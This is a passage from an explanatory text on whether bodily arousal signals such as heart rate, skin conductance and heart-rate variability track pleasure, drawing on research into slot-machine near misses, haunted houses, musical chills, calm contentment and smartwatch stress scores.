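Later research only partly supports Clark's finding that near misses reduce pleasure but increase the desire to play. In a Swedish study, players wanted to continue more when the symbol stopped short of the line and less when it went past, the reverse of the 2009 result. Later experiments by Clark and others found the same pattern as the Swedish study. Players may imagine one more step when the symbol stops short, but when it goes past they can see that they have already missed the win.

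Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, repeated the 2009 ratings twice with people playing online. Near misses again increased the desire to play, but players rated them as more pleasant than full misses, the opposite of the 2009 result. Clark also co-authored the published version, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), which notes that the team registered its plans in advance, making it hard to attribute the reversal to selective reporting.

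In *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss*, Jin and Yin (2026) had 30 students play a wheel of fortune that they believed they could stop by pressing a key. After the session, the students rated the pleasantness of near misses at 2.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.9 for full losses and 6.1 for wins. Their urge to go straight on to the next round averaged 5.6 for near misses, 4.7 for full losses and 4.9 for wins. Because the students were recalling their reactions to hundreds of rounds, their ratings may partly reflect how they thought a near miss should feel.

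It is therefore doubtful that near misses feel worse than other losses. The difference in pleasantness between near misses and wins is much larger and more consistent. In Jin and Yin's data, near misses were nearly four points less pleasant than wins on a seven-point scale, but the urge to keep playing was at least as strong after a near miss as after a win.

### Losses disguised as wins

Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. This makes possible another kind of loss, which researchers call a *loss disguised as a win*. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. She has lost five cents, but the machine plays music and animations much like those for a real win.

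*The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* summarizes two experiments by Dixon's group on skin conductance during play. In one, on a simulator, responses grew with the size of the win. In the other, on a commercial slot machine, wins produced larger responses than losses, but losses disguised as wins produced responses about as large as real wins did, so skin conductance was not an accurate measure of how well a player was doing.

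A loss disguised as a win is a slot machine payout smaller than the bet, accompanied by the sights and sounds of a win. A systematic review by Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) concluded that these sights and sounds make the losses exciting and lead players to overestimate how much they are winning. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) tested this by replacing the cheerful sounds with negative ones. Players' pauses after disguised losses became more like their pauses after ordinary losses, and their estimates of how often they had won fell.

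King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, describe a simulation that shows how easily a machine can produce such excitement. Researchers ran 5,000 spins of a slot game called Moneystorm at one credit per line. Bets on one line paid something back on 15.4 percent of spins, and bets on 20 lines on 47.9 percent. Both ways of playing returned 90.5 percent of the money bet. The player on 20 lines therefore got about three times as many payouts but lost 9,496 credits, compared with 475 for the player on one line. As an example of gambling research changing policy, King-Parker and Sharman cite rules that require different sounds for wins and disguised losses.

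A player who mistakes a loss for a win may be pleased for a few seconds, so losses disguised as wins are not quite a case of arousal without enjoyment. If she is pleased, a sensor reading that shows a small thrill is accurate for that moment, and would be misleading only if someone took it as evidence that her evening was going well.

### Do near misses keep people playing?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses prolong gambling, and the idea has remained popular. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, argue that the evidence is weak. In one often-cited experiment, people who had seen near misses on 30 percent of spins kept playing for an average of 10.3 spins after the wins stopped, compared with 5.9 for those who had seen them on 15 percent and 6.7 for those who had seen them on 45 percent. But a few very persistent players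 could have produced this difference. In another experiment, a near miss came before every win, so players had good reason to keep going after one.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, in which pigeons pecked a disk to light up a row of three circles and got food when all three were red. Once the food stopped, the birds pecked an average of 613 times when near misses replaced the wins and 784 times when less win-like losses did. In a second version, the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also recruited 296 students to play a similar game for money. Among the 178 who played long enough to reach the stage without wins, near misses again made no reliable difference.

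A third experiment weakens both these results and the earlier ones. Pisklak and colleagues taught pigeons that a colored circle meant food, and the birds pecked at it eagerly. Yet showing the circle on 80 percent of rounds instead of 20 percent did not keep them working any longer once the food stopped. If a signal that clearly excites pigeons does not keep them working longer, this kind of test may be unable to detect the effect of a near miss. King-Parker and Sharman report that critics also object to lighting up still circles one by one, because this leaves out the spinning reels that may make near misses effective.

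Other measures of behavior give mixed results. In Palmer's experiments, people played faster after near misses and bet more on the next spin. *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* raised the possibility that the arousal from near misses rewards players for losing. According to that paper's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, a preregistered replication by Stange and Dixon found that near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of scratch cards people bought. Near misses probably produce a brief urge that affects the next few seconds of play, but it is uncertain whether they keep people at the machine for longer.

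### When anticipation is enjoyable

Wanting was pleasant or at least calming in some of these cases, and unpleasant in others. Alcohol cues relaxed social drinkers, and people's brows relaxed when Korb and colleagues announced a treat. But alcohol cues made patients anxious, and smoking cues worsened smokers' moods. Perhaps anticipation feels good when people expect to get the reward and are content to want it. Someone who smells dinner cooking meets both conditions, while a patient trying to stay sober meets neither. A gambler who has just had a near miss has learned that the reward isn't coming. This explanation fits the cases, but it is a guess, because no experiment described here varied the two conditions separately.

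Enjoyment of the suspense may explain why people pay to gamble at all. In the experiments by Clark and by Hultman, the reel spun for about three to six seconds before it stopped. In the Swedish experiment, players' hearts began to slow before the result was clear, a sign of attention. Both teams asked how pleased people were with the result, but neither asked how much they had enjoyed the spin. A player could enjoy the suspense and then be disappointed by a near miss, and heart rate alone would not show when the enjoyment stopped.

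## When high arousal is enjoyed: scary entertainment and musical chills

Gamblers may enjoy the suspense of a spinning reel, and many people pay to be frightened. A wristband that classified every fast pulse and burst of sweating as distress would be wrong about an enjoyable night at a haunted house. This mistake is as easy to make as the opposite one, scoring a craving as a pleasure. Euronews' *Scientific study reveals scariest horror movie* (2026) announced that a new film had broken a heart-rate record. The viewers may have been terrified, but they may also have enjoyed it very much.

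### Fear that people enjoy

Researchers call this kind of enjoyment *recreational fear*. Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues (2020), in *Playing With Fear*, defined it as a mixed experience of fear and enjoyment. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in *Recreational Fear*, says this definition is too broad. A lottery winner may love having the money and fear that someone will cheat him out of it, but the fear adds nothing to his pleasure. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's wife enjoys the television series *True Detective* despite its scary scenes, not because of them. He therefore limits the term to "experiences and activities in which people derive enjoyment from their fearful emotions."

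His test is to imagine the same activity without the fear. A roller coaster passes because it would be less fun if it weren't frightening. Public speaking usually fails because few speakers enjoy it for the sense of danger. The enjoyment can also come later, such as when someone feels proud of getting through a haunted house.

Plain fear isn't enjoyable in this way. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, volunteers had larger skin conductance responses when they might get an electric shock than when they were safe. Their hearts also slowed more under threat, by an average of 4.4 beats per minute compared with 3.0 when safe. So someone sitting still and waiting for something nasty can be afraid without a racing pulse.

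People can also be excited without being afraid. Tashjian, Fedrigo and colleagues describe a 17-room, prison-themed haunted attraction in *Contextual and endogenous effects on physiology during a haunted house fear induction*. In the eighth room, visitors stand with bags over their heads while a firing squad shoots foam balls at them. In the twelfth, they fire the guns themselves. A visitor's heart might beat equally fast in both rooms, though only the eighth is meant to be frightening.

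### How much fear is enjoyable?

Andersen's team studied 110 visitors, aged 12 to 57, at Dystopia Haunted House in the Danish town of Vejle. The visitors wore heart-rate monitors as they walked through nearly 50 rooms of actors playing zombies and other monsters. Cameras filmed them at three places where something jumped out. At one of these, a blood-spattered man in a pig's head chased them with a chainsaw. Afterwards, the visitors rated their fear and enjoyment overall and at each of the three scares.

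Enjoyment rose with fear up to a point and then fell. Warren (2020), in *Not too scary, not too tame*, puts the peak at about 6 on a fear scale from 0 to 9. The simplest equation for such an inverted U is

enjoyment = *a* + *b* × fear − *c* × fear²

where *b* and *c* are positive. The curve peaks when fear equals *b* / 2*c*, so a peak at 6 means that *b* is 12 times *c*. It is also symmetrical, so fear ratings of 4 and 8 would predict the same enjoyment. The visitors' real curve may have been lopsided, but any inverted U has this ambiguity. Even a perfect fear sensor could not show whether a visitor was having fun without a record of where that visitor's peak lay, a problem for horror games that adapt to players' heart rates.

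The heart-rate results depended on the time scale. Visitors' reported fright rose roughly linearly with the size of long-term swings in their heart rates. Enjoyment tended to be highest among people with moderate fluctuations over periods of a few seconds, and lower among those with smaller or larger ones. Large, long-lasting departures from a person's normal heart rate often preceded unpleasant feelings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*.

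The pattern of heartbeats may therefore help measure enjoyment in ways that average heart rate cannot. But the researchers found this link among people who had chosen to visit a haunted house. Moderate fluctuations during a difficult phone call would not mean that the caller was enjoying it. The visitors also walked and sometimes ran through the rooms, which would have affected their heart rates.

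The researchers didn't assign visitors to different levels of fear, so the inverted U doesn't prove that extra fear reduced enjoyment. People who were already having a bad time may have found the monsters more frightening. Memory could also have affected the ratings, since visitors gave them only after leaving. In *Physiological and Affective Arousal Guide Metacognitive Reporting and Recall for Naturalistic Experiences*, Stasiak, Mitchell and colleagues studied another haunted house and concluded that arousal itself influences how people recall such events.

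PsyPost's *Controlled fear might temporarily alter brain patterns linked to depression* describes a later experiment in which 216 adults, with depressive symptoms ranging from minimal to severe, rated their fear and enjoyment after each scare in a haunted attraction. The inverted U appeared again, which makes memory a less likely explanation.

#### Excitement and enjoyment in horror films

People can also find a scare exciting without enjoying it much. In *The role of excitement and enjoyment*, Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024) asked 558 people to watch ten horror clips of 20 to 30 seconds and rate each from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for the five kinds of horror.

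| Kind of horror | Excitement | Enjoyment | Fear | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paranormal | 4.09 | 3.62 | 3.80 | 1.46 |
| Psychological | 3.83 | 2.96 | 2.73 | 1.32 |
| Monster | 3.12 | 2.95 | 2.57 | 2.07 |
| Killer | 2.85 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.69 |
| Gore | 2.66 | 2.32 | 2.36 | 3.50 |

Viewers found psychological horror considerably more exciting than monster scenes but enjoyed the two almost equally. Viewers who found the clips more disgusting enjoyed them less, but disgust had no reliable effect on excitement. These results come from ratings rather than sensor readings, but if a sensor tracked excitement, it would miss the displeasure that came from disgust.

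Kiss and colleagues found that enjoyment rose with fear, but their analysis fitted only straight lines. Their finding need not contradict the haunted-house results. Few people watching half a minute of film at home probably get as frightened as someone running from a chainsaw, so most viewers may have stayed in the range where enjoyment still rises with fear.

### Skin conductance in a haunted prison

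Tashjian and her team at the California Institute of Technology recorded visitors' sweating in a haunted prison with a firing squad, where the threats were too severe for a campus laboratory. In one room, a truck raced toward the visitors and stopped about 18 inches from the guardrail. In another, a vacuum sealed them against a wall under a latex sheet. The 156 adults in the study wore wrist sensors during the half-hour visit and rated their fear from 1 to 10 before and afterwards.

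People who reported more fear had more skin conductance responses, about 0.6 more per room for each extra point of fear, but their responses were not larger. Surprise attacks produced the strongest responses. On average, people expected their fear to reach 7.9 and afterwards rated it 7.2. The Recreational Fear Lab at Aarhus University, which Andersen co-directs, reported in September 2026 that visitors to Dystopia also tend to be too pessimistic in their forecasts.

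Visitors who went in with more friends and fewer strangers had a higher underlying level of skin conductance. Scientific American's *At a Haunted House, Friends Heighten the Terror* took this to mean that friends made the visit more frightening, and Tashjian and colleagues called it fear contagion. But reported fear was associated with the frequency of brief skin conductance responses, not with the underlying level. Young (2022), in *Study of haunted house visitors reveals how our bodies respond to threat*, points out that the researchers didn't ask about excitement, and that friends may have made people more excited rather than more afraid. Tashjian and colleagues also allow for this. The higher skin conductance could therefore reflect either fear spreading among friends or people having more fun together.

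### Why would anyone enjoy fear?

One explanation is that people enjoy fear when they know they are safe. In Anglo Files (2023), Mathias Clasen, the other director of the Aarhus laboratory, considers the playful context crucial because people can imagine a threat without being in danger. *Surfing uncertainty with screams* suggests that moderate fear should then be the most fun because resolving uncertainty is rewarding, especially when it concerns threats. A scare is less enjoyable if it is so tame that there is nothing to work out, or so overwhelming that there is too much.

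But viewers can feel safe even when the threat looks real. In the experiment by Kiss and colleagues, viewers enjoyed scenes more when they seemed more real. They were watching on their own screens, so they could find a scene convincing and still be sure that nothing would happen to them. An ideal test would show the same scenes without that assurance, but no ethics committee would approve it.

Perhaps the pleasure is relief and comes only when the fear ends. PsyPost's *Why we love to be scared* attributes this relief to a release of dopamine once the threat is over. The dopamine explanation is doubtful, because in the experiments on rats and people described earlier, dopamine was linked more closely to wanting than to pleasure. Relief itself is plausible, and the article mentions people who were less anxious after an intense haunted house.

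The psychologist Dolf Zillmann proposed a more specific mechanism, *excitation transfer*, in which arousal left over from a bad experience strengthens the good feeling that follows. People can understand that a situation has changed before their bodies calm down. When the heroine escapes, viewers know at once that the danger is over, but their hearts are still pounding, and this leftover arousal makes their joy more intense than relief alone would.

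Both explanations make the ending important. Martin (2019), in *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, describes an early experiment in which people watched programs with more or less suspense, with or without a resolved ending. They liked suspenseful programs best when the ending resolved the suspense. They also liked suspense without a resolution, though the effect was smaller, so the resolution can't be the only source of the pleasure. The inverted U is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of excitation transfer. If leftover arousal only amplified people's joy, the most frightened visitors should have been the happiest once they were safe.

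People may instead feel fear and pleasure at the same moment. Andersen describes visitors "screaming with both fear and delight," and Orlando (2023) suggests in *The Science of Recreational Fear* that some people may enjoy a pounding heart for its own sake. Andersen's visitors rated fear and enjoyment separately, so they could report both, whereas a single scale might have recorded the mixture as neutral. But they gave their ratings after leaving, so their answers can't show whether they felt the delight during the scare or seconds later. Separate ratings during the scare would help to distinguish mixed feelings from relief, though people might find it hard to give them at that moment.

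### Do people misread their own arousal?

In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion consists of bodily arousal plus the person's explanation for it. If so, arousal has no fixed meaning even to the person who feels it. Someone who can't explain a pounding heart might take it for joy in cheerful company and for anger in angry company. Psychologists call this mistake *misattribution of arousal*.

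Schachter and Singer told male students they were testing how a vitamin affected eyesight. They injected some with epinephrine, which makes the heart pound and the hands tremble, and others with salt water. They told some of the epinephrine group what to expect and told the rest either nothing about symptoms or the wrong ones. Each student then waited with an actor, who either flew paper planes and played with a hula hoop or grew furious over an insulting questionnaire.

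With the cheerful actor, students who had no correct explanation for their symptoms reported feeling happier than those who knew what to expect. But they were not reliably happier than students who had received salt water, so the drug may have had no effect. With the angry actor, students still rated themselves as slightly more happy than angry on average. In 1979, Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo, and separately Christina Maslach, ran similar experiments and found that unexplained arousal tended to feel unpleasant rather than produce the predicted cheerfulness.

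Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron tested the idea outdoors in 1974. A female interviewer stopped men on a swaying suspension bridge high above a Canadian river, or on a low, solid bridge nearby, and offered them her phone number. Nine of the 18 men who took it on the high bridge later called her, compared with two of 16 on the low one. Dutton and Aron suggested that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction. But the men had chosen which bridge to cross, and bold men may be more likely both to cross a frightening bridge and to call a stranger. In 1979, Douglas Kenrick, Robert Cialdini and Darwyn Linder reported that they had tried four times to find such an effect of fear and failed.

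Other experiments support a weaker claim, that arousal from one source can strengthen a feeling about something else. In 1981, Gregory White and his colleagues had men run in place before watching a video of a woman. Men who ran longer liked an attractive woman more and an unattractive one less. The exercise seems to have intensified their reactions without determining whether those reactions were favorable. This is close to excitation transfer, and it doesn't require people to create a new emotion out of the arousal.

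Li (2025), in *Manipulating Emotions through Virtual Reality*, calls the larger theory controversial and proposes virtual-reality horror games as a better way to produce the arousal. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* lists the theory among several rival accounts of how bodily changes relate to feelings, with no agreement on which is right.

### Musical chills

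Music provides the best case for using arousal signals to measure pleasure. Musical chills are strong emotional responses to music that come with goosebumps, shivers or tingling. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* notes that they also come with higher skin conductance, a faster heart rate and wider pupils. Horror films can also cause goosebumps and raise heart rate and skin conductance.

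Salimpoor, Benovoy and colleagues (2009), in *The Rewarding Aspects of Music Listening*, recruited people who reliably got chills from a piece of instrumental music. Each participant brought their own favorites and also listened to pieces that others had brought. The researchers compared the responses of someone who loved a three-minute excerpt with those of someone who felt neutral about the same excerpt. For example, one participant loved Barber's *Adagio for Strings* and was unmoved by the *Lacrimosa* from Mozart's Requiem, while another had the opposite reactions.

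As they listened, participants held down a button for neutral, low pleasure or high pleasure, and pressed another when they felt a chill. For people who loved the music, the table shows how the signals changed relative to moments in the same excerpts that they rated neutral.

| Signal | Low pleasure | High pleasure | Chills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | no significant change | +0.08 | +0.21 |
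| Heart rate (beats per minute) | +5.5 | +6.4 | +8.1 |
| Breathing (breaths per minute) | +6.2 | +7.8 | +11.2 |

The neutral listeners showed no significant changes at the same points in the music, so a faster tempo or a louder passage can't explain the results. Of 310 chills, 250 came while the listener was reporting high pleasure.

The signals still measured pleasure only roughly. Heart rate rose when listeners began to enjoy a piece, but did not reliably distinguish low pleasure from high pleasure or chills. The rise in skin conductance during chills had a standard deviation of 0.81, almost four times the average rise, so many chills must have produced little or no rise. The statistical tests also treated three-second stretches from only 26 people as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

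Arousal was linked to pleasure in Salimpoor and colleagues' experiment because the design excluded the unpleasant arm of the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal. The researchers left out people whose chills came from cold, surprise or fright, and did not use any piece that a listener found unpleasant. The remaining experiences ranged from neutral to ecstatic, so a stronger bodily response could indicate greater pleasure. The researchers themselves note that arousal need not be pleasant, and give fear and anxiety as counterexamples.

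Pleasure in music isn't always cheerful, either. The participants enjoyed pieces they thought were meant to sound sad as much as those meant to sound happy, and *Suppressing the Chills* connects chills with the mixed state of being moved. Anticipation can also raise skin conductance. *Music-Evoked Emotions* describes an experiment with five heartbreak songs in which listeners' skin conductance peaked just before the chorus and again as it began. The first peak may reflect wanting and the second liking, but only their timing distinguishes them.

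Someone playing a favorite album has chosen music they already enjoy, much as Salimpoor's participants did, so a rise in skin conductance during the best song probably reflects pleasure. If an app instead searched all available recordings for whatever raised skin conductance most, it could choose something the listener disliked, because a sudden scream might raise it as much as a favorite song.

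## Calm contentment, which arousal signals miss

Someone can also love a quiet piece of music without getting chills. A father singing a lullaby may enjoy it as much as the baby does, but a wristband would record only that his heart had slowed. Psychologists call feelings that are pleasant but not energizing *low-arousal positive states*. They include contentment after a good meal, serenity on an empty beach, relief an hour after a clear medical test, and the affection between a couple reading in the same room.

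Some psychologists doubt that calm is a positive emotion. Russell put it on the pleasant side of his map of emotions, but according to the textbook chapter *Positive Emotions*, David Watson and Auke Tellegen counted feelings as positive only if they were both pleasant and highly arousing. They placed calm at the low end of negative feeling. However, an absence of fear and distress isn't enough to make someone calm, since a patient under general anesthetic feels neither but isn't calm.

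The dispute has affected how researchers measure happiness. Watson helped write the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a questionnaire that many still use. Its ten positive items include "excited," "alert" and "strong," but not "calm" or "content," so it can miss some of the happiness that a heart-rate monitor also misses.

### What else a low reading can mean

Boredom, drowsiness, emotional numbness and depression can produce low arousal readings, just as calm contentment can. Drowsiness may be pleasant or unpleasant. These states don't always produce low readings, since bored people fidget and some depressed people are agitated.

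Suppose four people stay still for an hour, each with a pulse of about 62 and almost no skin responses. One is lying contentedly in a hammock after lunch, another is guarding an empty parking lot, a third is nodding off on a train, and the fourth is staring at a television two weeks after her mother's death, feeling nothing. Software that maximized arousal would try to rouse all four, including the person in the hammock. Software that minimized arousal would leave all four as they were. If it could choose their activities, it might rank taking a sedative above attending a dull lecture, and the lecture above dinner with friends.

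The other bodily measures are of limited help. The startle reflex distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant states best when arousal is high, and Behnke and colleagues found that positive emotions produce little or no consistent autonomic change. Asking people how they feel works better. In *Diurnal dynamics of stress and mood during COVID-19 lockdown*, people rated their calmness repeatedly during the day. Those with more depressive symptoms or greater loneliness reported less calm. Calm usually rose as the day went on, but not reliably among lonelier people. The associations were modest, but they suggest that people don't label every low-energy state "calm."

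### Which feelings people want

Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term *ideal affect* for the feelings people would like to have, as distinct from those they actually have. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* summarizes her theory that culture shapes these ideals. East Asian cultures encourage people to value calm, partly because showing excitement can harm relationships there. Latin American cultures encourage lively displays of feeling, which bring people together. People whose actual feelings are further from their ideal tend to have more severe depression. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* similarly reports that people in Confucian cultures want less excitement and more contentment than people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") ones.

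Chim, Hogan, Tsai and colleagues (2017) ran four studies for *Valuing Calm Enhances Enjoyment of Calming (vs. Exciting) Amusement Park Rides* and found that valuing calm made people enjoy calming rides and exercise more, relative to exciting ones. Two people whose hearts race equally on a roller coaster may therefore differ in how much they enjoy it.

In 2020 the polling company Gallup asked people in 116 countries and territories whether they would rather live an exciting life or a calm one. Crabtree and Lai report in *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* that 72 percent chose a calm life and 16 percent an exciting one. The table shows five of the eleven regions.

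| Region | Prefer excitement | Prefer calm | Want both |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 10% | 85% | 3% |
| Latin America | 15% | 82% | 3% |
| United States and Canada | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Western Europe | 24% | 68% | 7% |
| South Asia | 16% | 56% | 24% |

East Asia comes first, as Tsai's theory would suggest, but Latin America is unexpectedly close behind. The question's wording may explain this, because a calm life can mean a safe one, free of debt, crime and illness, and a person could want that and still love noisy parties. Gallup also asked during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when safety may have seemed especially attractive. Joshanloo (2022), in *Mental Balance in 116 Nations*, found that the preference for calm was slightly stronger in countries where people reported more worry, sadness, stress and anger. The poll is good evidence that most people don't want a life of constant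 excitement, but weaker evidence that they prefer calm feelings to excited ones.

Across countries, preferring a calm life was almost unrelated to having one. Joshanloo combined three questions, on feeling calm, at peace with life and in balance, into a national score, which had a correlation of −0.05 with the preference for a calm life.

### How much calm contributes to well-being

In the same 2020 survey, 72 percent of adults said they had felt calm during a lot of the previous day, according to Baptist News Global, and 70 percent had smiled or laughed a lot. The latest figures in Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing*, for 2025, are 72 percent for smiling or laughing, 71 percent for feeling well-rested and 70 percent for enjoyment. Gallup's yearly index of positive experiences has no question about calm. In a separate 2022 Gallup survey on related feelings, covering 142 countries, 59 percent of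 people felt that the various aspects of their lives were in balance, according to PR Newswire.

These percentages show how common calm is, but not how much it adds to happiness. In two online surveys of American adults, with 207 and 184 participants, people rated how good they had felt over the past week and how strongly they had felt the ten energetic feelings on Watson's questionnaire and six quieter ones: calm, content, peaceful, relaxed, safe and secure. Beyond the effects of age and gender, the energetic feelings explained 59 percent of the variation in how good people had felt in the first survey and 61 percent in the second. The quieter feelings explained another 15 and 11 percent.

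Those additions understate the importance of calm. People who felt energetic also tended to feel calm, and the analysis credited the overlap to the energetic feelings. When the researchers considered both together, the calm feelings predicted feeling good at least as strongly as the energetic ones. They also predicted lower stress and anxiety, and the energetic feelings added nothing to that prediction. Energetic feelings were better predictors of gratitude and a sense of meaning. But the calm feelings included "safe" and "secure", which are not obviously low-arousal, so some of the apparent contribution of calm may have come from feeling safe.

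Feeling calm on a particular day is only weakly related to how people judge their lives as a whole. The World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* used Gallup's 2020 data, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. These ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with feeling calm the day before and 0.25 with feeling at peace with life. After adjustment for income, health, friendships and many other factors, people who had felt calm rated their lives only 0.02 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while people at peace with their lives rated them 0.46 points higher. But the adjustment also covered enjoyment, worry and stress, so it may have removed much of what calm contributes. Being at peace with life may also be more a judgment than a feeling, which would make it more similar to the life rating.

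Calm seems to matter more as people age. Lomas and Crabtree, in *Calmness Linked to Higher Wellbeing in Older People*, report that 68 percent of people aged 15 to 34 had felt calm the previous day, compared with at least 80 percent in every age group from 55 up. Enjoyment hardly varied with age. Among people aged 65 or older, those who had felt calm rated their lives one point higher than those who had not. A measure of happiness based on arousal would therefore be especially likely to underrate older people's happiness.

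### Heart-rate variability as a sign of calm

Heart-rate variability is the most promising signal for detecting calm, because its fast, breathing-related part depends on the vagus nerve. The clinical psychologist Paul Gilbert has proposed that contentment comes from a soothing system involving the vagus nerve and the body's own opioids, separate from a dopamine-based system that drives people to pursue things. If he is right, vagal activity might distinguish contentment from boredom, even though people sit still in both states.

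Researchers have mostly tested a broader idea, that people with more vagal activity at rest are happier in general. In *Vagally-Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Indices of Well-Being* (2017), Sloan, Schwarz and colleagues describe several small studies that supported it. In one study of undergraduates, those with higher resting heart rate variability reported more positive moods and more optimism, but not fewer negative moods. Most of the other studies also used students, and the most representative had only 73 adults.

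In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Kogan, Gruber and colleagues (2013) found that people with moderate vagal activity had higher life satisfaction and less depression than people at either extreme. Later studies found a similar pattern for positive emotion, according to Spangler and colleagues (2021). *Vagal Tank Theory* predicts that higher resting vagal activity helps people manage stress and regulate emotion, but it allows for this pattern as a limit on that prediction, since some biological processes may stop being helpful at extreme levels. If the pattern is real and causal, an optimizer that kept increasing heart rate variability would eventually make people less happy.

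Sloan and colleagues ran a much larger study of 967 Americans aged 34 to 83, who sat quietly for 11 minutes while electrodes recorded their heartbeats. Resting heart rate variability had no reliable relation to happiness, life satisfaction, purpose in life or positive feelings. Lower variability was linked to more negative feelings, but only after the researchers adjusted for age, exercise, smoking and other factors. In the undergraduate study, variability was linked to positive moods but not to negative ones. Because the results differ between studies, the underlying relation is probably weak.

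Many of the questionnaires were completed more than two years before the heart recordings, which could have hidden a real connection. But participants answered the questions about happiness and life satisfaction during the same visit as the recording, and those answers showed no connection either. A more serious limitation is that the analysis fitted straight lines. Suppose well-being averages 6 out of 10 among people with low variability, 7 among those with medium and 6 among those with high. The best straight line through these points is flat, even though well-being differs between the groups. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that more variability is always better, but not against the curve that Kogan and colleagues found. They also don't show whether variability tracks calm in particular, because "calm and peaceful" was only one of six items in the main measure of positive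 feelings.

Longer recordings have not produced a clearer signal. In *Subjective well-being and month-long LF/HF ratio among deskworkers*, 169 people measured their pulse through a webcam while they worked, over four weeks. The researchers calculated the ratio of slower changes in heart rate to faster, breathing-related ones. The ratio did not differ between people with high and low life satisfaction, or between those with more and less positive emotion, but it was higher in people who scored low on a questionnaire about flourishing. That difference is hard to interpret because, as Sloan and colleagues note, nobody has extracted a pure measure of one branch of the nervous system from the slower changes.

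#### Breathing, fitness and age

Slow breathing can make a calm person look less calm. Sloan and colleagues measured heart-rate changes at 0.15 to 0.40 cycles per second, or 9 to 24 breaths a minute. When someone relaxes and takes six deep breaths a minute, the breathing-related changes occur at 0.10 cycles per second, below that range. Their score for vagal activity could then fall, even as RMSSD, which has no such cutoff, rises. People who train their heart-rate variability also raise it by breathing slowly.

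Endurance training slows the resting heart and usually increases heart rate variability, so an unhappy marathon runner may have higher variability than a contented person who doesn't train. Medicines can also affect variability. In Sloan and colleagues' sample, 22 percent of people took a drug that reduces parasympathetic activity and 14 percent took one that increases it.

Heart rate variability falls with age, but Gallup found that calm becomes more common. A sensor that ranked people by raw variability would therefore tend to rate 25-year-olds as calmer than 70-year-olds, the opposite of what they report. Comparing each person with their own usual reading would remove most of the effects of age and fitness, but not the effect of breathing.

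### Does calm matter less because it is milder?

Calm pleasures can be intense too, like a hot bath after a day in the cold, so arousal signals can miss strong pleasures as well as faint ones.

Even if calm pleasures are usually milder, they can last much longer. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who founded utilitarianism, held that the value of a pleasure depends on its duration as well as its intensity. If the intensity stays constant,

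total pleasure = intensity × time

Suppose that a woman rates pleasure from 0 (neutral) to 10. A roller coaster gives her 9 for three minutes, and an evening with a book gives her 3 for two hours:

roller coaster: 9 × 3 = 27

evening with a book: 3 × 120 = 360

Now suppose that her heart beats 50 times a minute faster than usual during the 3-minute ride and 5 times a minute slower than usual during the 120 minutes she reads. A device that added up her extra heartbeats would score the ride at 50 × 3 = 150 and the evening at −5 × 120 = −600, even though the evening gave her more pleasure.

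These numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that a rating of 9 means three times as much pleasure as a rating of 3, which nobody knows how to check. But for the ride to match the evening, each minute would have to be worth 40 minutes of reading. Some moments may be worth that much, such as seeing a newborn child for the first time, and people can go on enjoying the memory for decades. The evening might also grow dull, but if the woman's pleasure faded steadily from 3 to 0 over the two hours, it would still total 180, more than six times as much as the ride.

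## What a wearable stress score shows in daily life

Several companies sell watches that turn heartbeat data into a *stress score*, a number that summarizes bodily activation. About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), so a stress score is probably the measure of arousal many people know best. Researchers have compared these scores with what wearers say they feel.

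### From reflected light to a score

The Garmin Vivosmart 4, a wristband used in several of the studies below, shines light into the skin and measures how much is reflected. *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes* explains that blood in the arteries absorbs light better than the surrounding tissue, so the reflected light rises and falls with each pulse. The time between dips approximates the interval between heartbeats. If dips come at 0, 800, 1,650, 2,440 and 3,280 milliseconds, the intervals are 800, 850, 790 and 840, the same four that gave an RMSSD of 53.5 in the earlier example.

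Garmin's score comes from software by the Finnish company Firstbeat, whose *Stress and Recovery Analysis Method Based on 24-hour Heart Rate Variability* (2014) describes the main steps. The software first corrects missed and false beats, then calculates RMSSD and several other measures of heart-rate variability. From the same beats, it estimates how fast the person is breathing and how much oxygen they are using. It then divides the recording into stretches in which the readings are stable. It labels stretches with high oxygen use as physical activity. It labels the rest "recovery" if it infers that the parasympathetic branch dominates, and "stress" if it infers that the sympathetic branch does. It also adjusts for the person's age, sex, size and fitness, and for the lowest and highest heart rates it has recorded from them.

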